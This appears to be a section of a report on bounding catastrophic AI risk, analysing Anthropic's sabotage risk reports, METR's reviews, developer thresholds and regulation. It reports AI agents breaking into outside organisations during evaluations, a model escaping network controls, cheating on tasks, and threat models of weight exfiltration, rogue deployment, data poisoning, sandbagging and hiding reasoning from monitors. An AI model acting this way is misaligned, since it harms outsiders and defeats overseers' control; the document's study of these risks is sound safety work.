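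Developers could bound misuse more easily if they could limit how capable a model an attacker could make. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more promising, because an attacker can't reactivate what a model never learned. Studies they cite found that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning much better.

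The gpt-oss study offers only weak evidence on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting the data back. But the result also means that halving the data did little to reduce the hazard.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) is less encouraging about filtering. It reports that attackers may be able to use fine-tuning to recover filtered abilities in models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than ordinary text. One such model, Evo 2, didn't need fine-tuning. The researchers trained a simple program to make predictions from the model's internal activity, and these predictions, including some about how harmful a virus would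 be, were about as good as those from a model trained without the filter. A developer who tested only Evo 2's ordinary answers would have set the upper bound on misuse too low.

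## Lists of harm pathways for autonomous agents, and the incidents of 2026

A developer worried about misuse can build the most dangerous version of its model and test that. This helps less in assessing what a model might do unprompted while working as an agent, because the harm depends on what the model tries to do, what it has access to and who is monitoring it, and no capability test combines all three. Anthropic has instead listed a few ways a model's own actions could lead towards a catastrophe, and argues that each is unlikely.

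### From the pilot report to eight pathways

When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, they knew of no other leading developer that had published a complete argument of this kind. The report deals mainly with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began. They found a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of *misaligned* actions (those serving goals the developer did not intend) contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they did not claim to have met a risk level set in advance. A bounding argument needs such a level, so these reports are less strict than a reactor analysis.

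Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the company included nearly the same material in a broader Risk Report that month. In both, *sabotage* means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The model might do this because it always has dangerous goals, because it has them in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

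Anthropic lists eight pathways. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how hard the most difficult action would be (complexity). It also grades how much reassurance monitoring and the model's lack of *propensity* (inclination to try) provide.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
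| 2. Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| 5. Copying a model to an outside computer and running it there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6. Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
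| 7. Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| 8. Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

The eight pathways Anthropic chose are intermediate events that could make a catastrophe possible later. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of them or something similar. The list resembles a fault tree that stops a few branches short of the final harm. Analysts therefore don't have to predict exactly how a sabotaged safety programme, for example, would end in disaster, which nobody could do in detail.

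Six of the eight pathways take place within Anthropic. The company expects its models to get powerful access there first, and a model there to have the best chance of obtaining computing power or shaping later models. It thinks governments account for most of the risk outside AI developers.

Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the chance is *P* without sabotage, and sabotage on that scale has probability *s*, then

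added risk = *s* × 0.5 × *P*.

If *P* were 1 in 100 and *s* were 1 in 1,000 (both invented values), the added risk would be 5 in a million. Anthropic doesn't publish *P* or *s*, so a reader can't convert "very low" into a frequency or compare it with a cut-off.

Anthropic calls its list "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each pathway would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. The pathways must therefore cover the worst cases too, which representative scenarios usually don't.

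### Rare and simple actions

Anthropic bases its reassurance largely on the frequency and complexity columns. If a pathway requires many misaligned actions, the model would need a consistent bad goal, which the company's tests should have revealed. If it requires very difficult actions, the model would probably make a mistake that somebody would notice.

Monitoring also works better against bad actions that are repeated. An automatic monitor reads at least 10 per cent of the prompts that most Anthropic staff send to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A single bad action therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of being sampled. With 22 bad actions in separate prompts, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent, though the monitor would still have to recognise it as bad.

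Both arguments are weakest for actions that are rare and simple, and no pathway with a stated rating has that combination. Anthropic could reply that one simple action is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is plausible while people check most of a model's work but becomes less plausible as models get more access. The company acknowledges that it has to rely more on pathway-specific safeguards when a pathway requires neither frequent nor complex actions.

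### From premise to rating on one pathway

In the fifth pathway, Claude Opus 4.6 copies its own weights or another model's to an outside server, sets up software to run them, and pays for or steals more computing power. It could then operate without Anthropic's monitoring. The premise is that this takes few misaligned actions but very difficult ones, since leaking the weights unnoticed requires planning and a knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The company gives five reasons for thinking serious harm unlikely:

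- *Monitoring* (moderate). The model would very likely reveal its plan in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Anthropic thinks it more likely than not that its monitors would detect a failed attempt.
- *Lack of propensity* (moderate). Anthropic does not believe that the model has consistent hidden goals that would lead it to try.
- *Limited stakes* (moderate). A model that escaped would still be a long way from causing irreversible harm. Catching one in the act might even reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add.
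- *Security around the weights* (weak). Limits on outgoing data, for example, make a large file harder to remove.
- *Limited ability to support itself* (weak). An escaped model might run out of money or break down.

The first reason depends heavily on repeated failures. Suppose the monitors catch 60 per cent of failed attempts, and the model fails three times before it succeeds. If the detections are independent, the chance that all three failures go unnoticed is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. But a model that could hide its reasoning from the monitors might go unnoticed all three times, and it might also have hidden its goals when Anthropic tested it. The monitoring and propensity reasons, both graded "moderate", could therefore fail together.

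Anthropic rates the risk from all eight pathways together as "very low but not negligible". It doesn't rate this pathway separately or multiply the five factors. The overall rating applies both to the risk its own models add and to the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

### Pathways that are not on the list

In a passage on other pathways, Anthropic says that "we don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood". It therefore claims only that the eight pathways, together with any others with similar risk factors and mitigations, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

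This is a version of the covering test, since an unlisted pathway doesn't weaken the argument if the same safeguards can deal with it. But somebody has to identify the pathway before checking whether the safeguards can handle it, as with the evacuation plan at West. Without that check, the claim is little more than a tautology.

Anthropic is more specific about when its argument would stop applying. It lists 13 claims that the argument relies on, with an example of what could undermine each. The examples include a new model fine-tuned with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last one, a setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing, and evidence that a major government relies heavily on an AI model for important decisions. Listing such conditions is better than giving a bound without them, but none of the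 13 claims requires hacking tests to stay cut off from the internet.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR received an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible. It also agrees, without flagging any significant problem, that a good case against all eight pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall.

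METR was less satisfied with the evidence about individual pathways. It found significant issues in the reasoning on pathways 1, 4 and 8, the three for which Anthropic called lack of propensity a strong factor. Anthropic's evidence for this factor came from its *alignment assessment*, which tests for misaligned goals and behaviour. METR thought that the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. METR was also "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

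METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It did not use identical software or checks for the two models, so the increase is uncertain. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but METR took it as a sign that other misbehaviour might have escaped notice.

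METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's evidence for a limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, according to its report, thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Follow-up questions can clear up a misunderstanding, but they can also pressure people to change their answers. METR thought it was still feasible to design tests that would establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and wanted predictions that a test could prove wrong.

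The reviewers also said they were more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. By the rule of three, four weeks without an event puts the upper limit on its frequency at 39 a year. Such a short record provides almost no evidence about the frequency of catastrophes, but it is more useful as evidence against problems that would have shown up almost at once, such as an ability that testers had badly underestimated.

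METR (2026) published two versions of its review in March, because Anthropic revised the report in response to the first. The changes let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had a right to veto publication, and METR says the only redaction reworded one minor point. METR still wanted to add a condition to the list of 13, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Without it, the case on pathway 7 could fail even if every listed condition held.

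### What agents inside four companies could do

A report on one model can miss risks that depend on how a company uses all its models together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assesses companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

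METR focused on a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the means (the ability to take harmful actions), the motive (a tendency to attempt them) and the opportunity (safeguards weak enough for an attempt to succeed). It concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down.

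METR had agreed with Anthropic that pathway 6, which also involves a rogue deployment, added little to the expected risk of catastrophe. The two judgments are compatible, because agents might start a rogue deployment that the company shuts down before it does serious harm. But the industry report shows that the bound depends more on a company's ability to stop a rogue deployment than on its ability to prevent one. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned a repeat in late 2026, so its bound held for only a short time.

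The narrower question let METR examine one kind of event across several companies, but it left out others, such as poisoned training data. The pilot also had limits as an independent check. Companies could withdraw silently before approving any information about themselves, and could redact what they did not want published. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. But it stands by its conclusions, and no company had the right to approve the final report.

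### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

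Anthropic's eight pathways describe its own models, so they were not meant to cover this attack, and a reader who used them as a general list would not find it there. The nearest entry is rogue internal deployment, which was also METR's subject. It fits imperfectly because OpenAI started the agents on purpose but did not authorise what they did next. METR's word "small" also seems wrong for 700 agents, though METR was judging models from four months earlier and had warned that the situation would change.

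The test's isolation failed, as did any assumption that testing one agent shows what many will do. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing an attack, a test of a single agent would almost never produce a proposal. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance of at least one proposal is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can communicate, hundreds of others may then follow the one that made it. The covering test therefore includes the number of agents and their ability to communicate, just as it included the number of stations for the pumping company.

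The attack also bears on an argument Anthropic made in February. The company said that if information that made agents misaligned spread to hundreds of them over a few days, a human operator would probably come across it, and the company could probably stop the spread in time. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. This delay suggests that a developer should test a claim like Anthropic's with an exercise before relying on it, though it does not refute the claim, because OpenAI's monitoring may have differed from Anthropic's.

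### The breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluation instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

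None of the eight pathways covers these breaches, partly because the definition of sabotage is limited to a model tampering with the organisation it works in. These models broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic could appeal to its clause about other pathways, but only if similar safeguards applied. Anthropic acknowledged in its February report that automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of its models, and many of its other safeguards protect its own code and weights.

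The breaches also fit the rare and simple combination that the list lacks. Hacking was the assigned task and only the target was wrong, so a model did not need a secret plan or hidden goal. Because everyone involved assumed that the target was a simulation, nobody had reason to treat a successful attack as an emergency.

Anthropic first found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but a Claude model reviewing a transcript may overlook the same things as the model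 that produced it.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic published its February report and before METR cited weeks without a major incident as evidence in the model's favour. METR was referring to public use, which did not include this incident, and might not have considered the breach major. Even so, the model's record looked better than it was because nobody had noticed the breach.

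In a footnote, Anthropic's February report assumed that small-scale use of a new model before its assessment was complete would not seriously undermine the conclusions, provided that people consistently supervised or monitored any ability the model had to affect the real world. In this case, nobody knew in January that the model had such an ability. The condition protects against known connections to the real world, but people are least likely to supervise or monitor an accidental one.

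All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so one faulty arrangement can account for them all. That makes similar incidents easier to prevent, but it also means the four are not independent evidence about Claude's behaviour. They happened in the kind of tests developers use to show how dangerous a model is, so an analyst who lists release pathways has to include the tests themselves.

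### AISI's 122 runs

In the exercise with live internet access described earlier, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Anthropic says the incident occurred during testing of Claude Mythos 5 and that it plans to assess the transcripts itself.

AISI had given the agents that access on purpose, so isolation did not fail here. The agents broke the assumption that they would attack only authorised targets. A developer could have counted the instructions as only a weak safeguard on the choice of target, because the agents took one unsanctioned action per six runs.

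Anthropic's two pathways outside the company, sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments, don't cover this either. AISI is a government body, but its agents acted against outsiders and did not mislead officials. The February report also says that Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users and relied on them to report problems. AISI reported this incident, but another customer might not have noticed it or might have chosen not to report it.

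### Whether the incidents broke a bound

A defender of the published reports can argue that these incidents do not contradict them. Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe, and none occurred. It never claimed that its models would cause no harm, and breaking into a few organisations does not make a global disaster much more likely. Two of the three cases arose in tests with the usual safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. By the same standard, the accident at Three Mile Island did not contradict the plant's bounding scenario, because the dose to the public stayed far below the limit.

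This defence is right about the conclusion but leaves out the premises. Nobody can observe enough catastrophes to check a bound on them directly, so a reviewer accepts the bound because of its premises. An invented example shows how differently the two kinds of evidence count. A reviewer is 90 per cent confident that a company isolates its tests well. With good isolation, the chance of a breach this year is 2 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. With poor isolation, the chance of a breach rises to 50 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000.

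If the year passes without a catastrophe, and the reviewer learns nothing else, confidence in the isolation rises from 90 to 90.01 per cent. If there is a breach, confidence falls to

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 26 per cent.

The reviewer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should then rise from about 2 in 10,000 to between 7 and 8 in 10,000. The risk is still small, so the claim that "no bound was broken" may be true, but the original argument no longer supports the earlier figure.

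A failed premise weakens only the arguments that depend on it. A breach of an outside company weakens any claim that relies on isolation, on the monitoring of tests, or on a model staying within its assigned task, but not the case that Claude would struggle to poison training data undetected. The incidents are also evidence that the list is incomplete, since all three involved harm to outsiders and no listed pathway mentions it.

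Anthropic and its critics have also disagreed about what caused its breaches. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, repeats a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress that attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and which Anthropic later walked back. The cause matters for the remedy, because correcting a network setting will not change a model's goals. It matters less for the bound, because Anthropic's own threat model includes innocent mistakes and an outside company suffers the same break-in whatever the model was trying to achieve.

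### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk estimate had begun to rise before the summer. Its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In August the company raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

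By giving that reason, Anthropic concedes part of the critics' argument. If the absence of a catastrophe had been enough to settle the rating, the incidents would have given Anthropic no reason to change it. But neither the old rating nor the new one has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how many more incidents would raise the rating from "low" to "moderate".

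Anthropic also restructured its argument in the August report, which covers the period to 15 July. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is now a separate claim, so a reviewer can challenge the completeness of the list directly. The report assesses the risk from each pathway separately and has sections on monitoring and sandboxing during training and evaluations. Anthropic lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes. The same report disclosed the eleven-month classifier gap described earlier. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the document moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

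METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

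## Who must prove the bound, and what happens when it cannot be shown

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, which is weaker than showing that they had and leaves open what Anthropic should do. In the 1960s, an applicant for a reactor licence had to persuade the AEC, which could refuse. AI developers mostly judge their own evidence, and each has its own rule for what to do when that evidence is unclear.

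### Three claims about a danger level

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability of *D*, and the test results are compatible with any true capability from *L* to *U*. A developer might make any of these claims:

- The tests show that the model is below the danger level (*U* < *D*).
- The tests do not show that the model has reached the danger level (*L* < *D*).
- The tests cannot rule out that the model has reached the danger level (*U* ≥ *D*).

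Only the claim that *U* < *D* is a bound. If *D* is 70 and the range runs from 55 to 80, the other two claims are both true, although one sounds reassuring and the other alarming. The burden of proof then decides whether the developer can release the model. It can if critics have to prove danger, but not if it has to prove safety.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Suppose a quick test leaves a range of 30 to 95, and a thorough one narrows it to 72 to 78. If critics have to prove danger, the developer can release the model after the quick test but not after the thorough one, so it benefits from testing less. If the developer has to prove safety, the quick test is not enough to permit release.

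It doesn't follow that a developer should always have to prove safety beyond doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and *R* the loss from restricting a safe one. Restricting has the lower expected loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or

*p* > *R*/(*R* + *H*).

If *H* is 99 times *R*, the developer should restrict the model once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If the two losses are equal, it should restrict the model only if danger is more likely than not. Nobody can put firm numbers on *H* and *R* for an advanced model, but a developer can reasonably restrict a model it believes is probably safe.

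### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology anyway. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers on its conversations and prepared to close suspicious accounts. In February 2026 it applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model,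 and set up a scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access.

A developer makes a *precautionary classification* when it treats a model as dangerous because it can't show otherwise. This spares the developer a long argument about a borderline model. But an outsider can't tell from the label alone whether the model was only just close enough to the threshold to be in doubt or well past it.

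GPT-6 Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

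The doubt led to extra computing and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

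For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's monitoring rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the work. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to stop the work if they can't. A fast agent could still do a lot of damage in that hour.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had leaked into Astra's training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out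 of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system where it had started with few permissions.

Astra's release began two days later, despite the Critical label. Because of the label, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the dangerous ability, so its case depended on safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. At first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later.

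The evidence for those safeguards was mixed. In a set of attempts to trick the models into fulfilling forbidden requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Astra therefore still failed to refuse about one in 12. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But in the AISI simulation described earlier, Astra attacked outside its task far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave and ranked them in opposite orders, so a good result in one doesn't show that a model will do well in the other.

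### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones. The threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use such weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

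The company therefore needs two different arguments for the same model. It accepts that the hazard is present for known weapons and relies on safeguards such as classifiers, but for novel weapons it relies on a limit to what the model can do. If the classifiers stopped running, as they did on the contractors' platforms, the argument about known weapons would fail at once, but the one about novel weapons would be unaffected.

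Anthropic's classification is more informative than a single label of "dangerous", and it lets the company match restrictions to the hazard. But "has not reached the threshold" could mean that the tests show the model is below the threshold, or only that they don't show it is above. Testers can't ask a model to help build a new weapon and see whether the weapon works, so they depend on indirect tasks and expert opinion. Anthropic's similar finding for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, relied heavily on the judgment of a few experts.

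### What METR checked

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the developer's evidence for it inadequate. METR (2026) did so in May when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

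Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them. Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier.

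METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a basic fault in that survey. The lowest answer employees could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in 1,000, so even unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent. It also noted that the survey's title and introduction told employees the company would use the survey to help rule a dangerous capability in or out, which might have encouraged low answers.

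METR also found that one of the five employees Anthropic questioned again had never directly answered. The accurate result was 15 answers of "less than 50 per cent" and one missing answer. By counting the missing answer as a "no", Anthropic treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety.

The reasoning also had gaps. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If people still did a tenth of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast. METR was "uncertain" whether the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. Using AI research to stand in for other fields is a covering claim, because it assumes that a model that can't automate AI research can't automate anything equally dangerous. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

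The reviewers accepted the conclusion because they had other evidence, including their own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that it had automated an important field. Without that evidence, they would have asked Anthropic for much more information.

The review has two versions because Anthropic planned to correct its report. The updated version drops two issues, one significant and one minor, including the miscounted answer, but still finds the evidence inadequate. Correcting the count made the report more accurate, but it did not make the survey better at detecting small risks.

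The review also came late. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If a review takes two months and a new model arrives every two months, reviewers may always be checking the bound for the previous model.

### Duties in Europe, California and Illinois

The European Union's Code of Practice, introduced earlier, puts the burden on the developer. A developer that signs the code has to assess at least four kinds of *systemic risk*: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it must:

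1. write scenarios of how the risk could lead to harm, in suitable number and detail;
2. model the risk from those scenarios, using methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be;
3. define what it will accept, normally as levels of capability, with at least one level that the model has not yet reached;
4. leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability, and safeguards that someone gets round or switches off;
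5. go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

The safety margin matters most when the evidence is unclear. If the plausible range of a model's capability extends past the limit, a developer that took the margin seriously could not accept the risk. But the code doesn't require the scenarios to be bounding. A developer could model several typical scenarios well and still leave out the worst. The developer also sets its own limits, although it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

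California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, defines its subject more exactly. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

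- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A numerical limit makes it easier to say what a bound should cover, but SB 53's definition leaves out a lot. In the earlier example, 10,000 accounts used a model to defraud people of $1 billion. This would not be catastrophic under SB 53, because the loss came from many separate frauds, people directed the model, and the total did not exceed $1 billion. A risk must also be "foreseeable", so the definition is little help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

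SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their assessments. They don't have to prove to a regulator that a model is below a fixed level of risk before they release it. A developer that published a weak threshold and kept to it could comply and still have no good bound.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks, but a bound that holds under one definition does not necessarily hold under the other. For example, a manipulation campaign that killed nobody might be a systemic risk in Europe but not a catastrophic risk in California.

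Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. How far an audit supports a bound depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could establish that the developer held its survey, recorded the answers and obtained the right signatures. But METR objected that the survey could not support the conclusion even if carried out perfectly. To find such a fault, an auditor needs the authority to question the method, access to the underlying evidence and enough technical knowledge to understand it.

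### Safety cases before training

The incidents of 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it, so a safety case made only before release comes too late to cover that period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

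The case would cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines the model, and how it monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

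The dissent could help with the gaps that earlier sections describe, because one person's job is to find what the case leaves out. The vetoes also shift the burden of proof, since supporters of a run must convince every reviewer instead of a majority. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI proposes to give auditors enough access to verify the case, which would help if the auditors were independent and could publish their findings.

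thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about its reliance on lists. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right for a bounding argument, because a blocked attempt is evidence about how much the safeguard has to do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes another limit, that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company.

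OpenAI had a recent practical reason to make such a proposal. On 20 September, a model in training got around the network controls through a faulty setting and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control shortens the response once someone has decided to act, but the decision may take much longer.

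By November OpenAI was using the new procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached outside users. It had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the confined environment. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and stayed within its authority.

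On 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor how the model works. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds.

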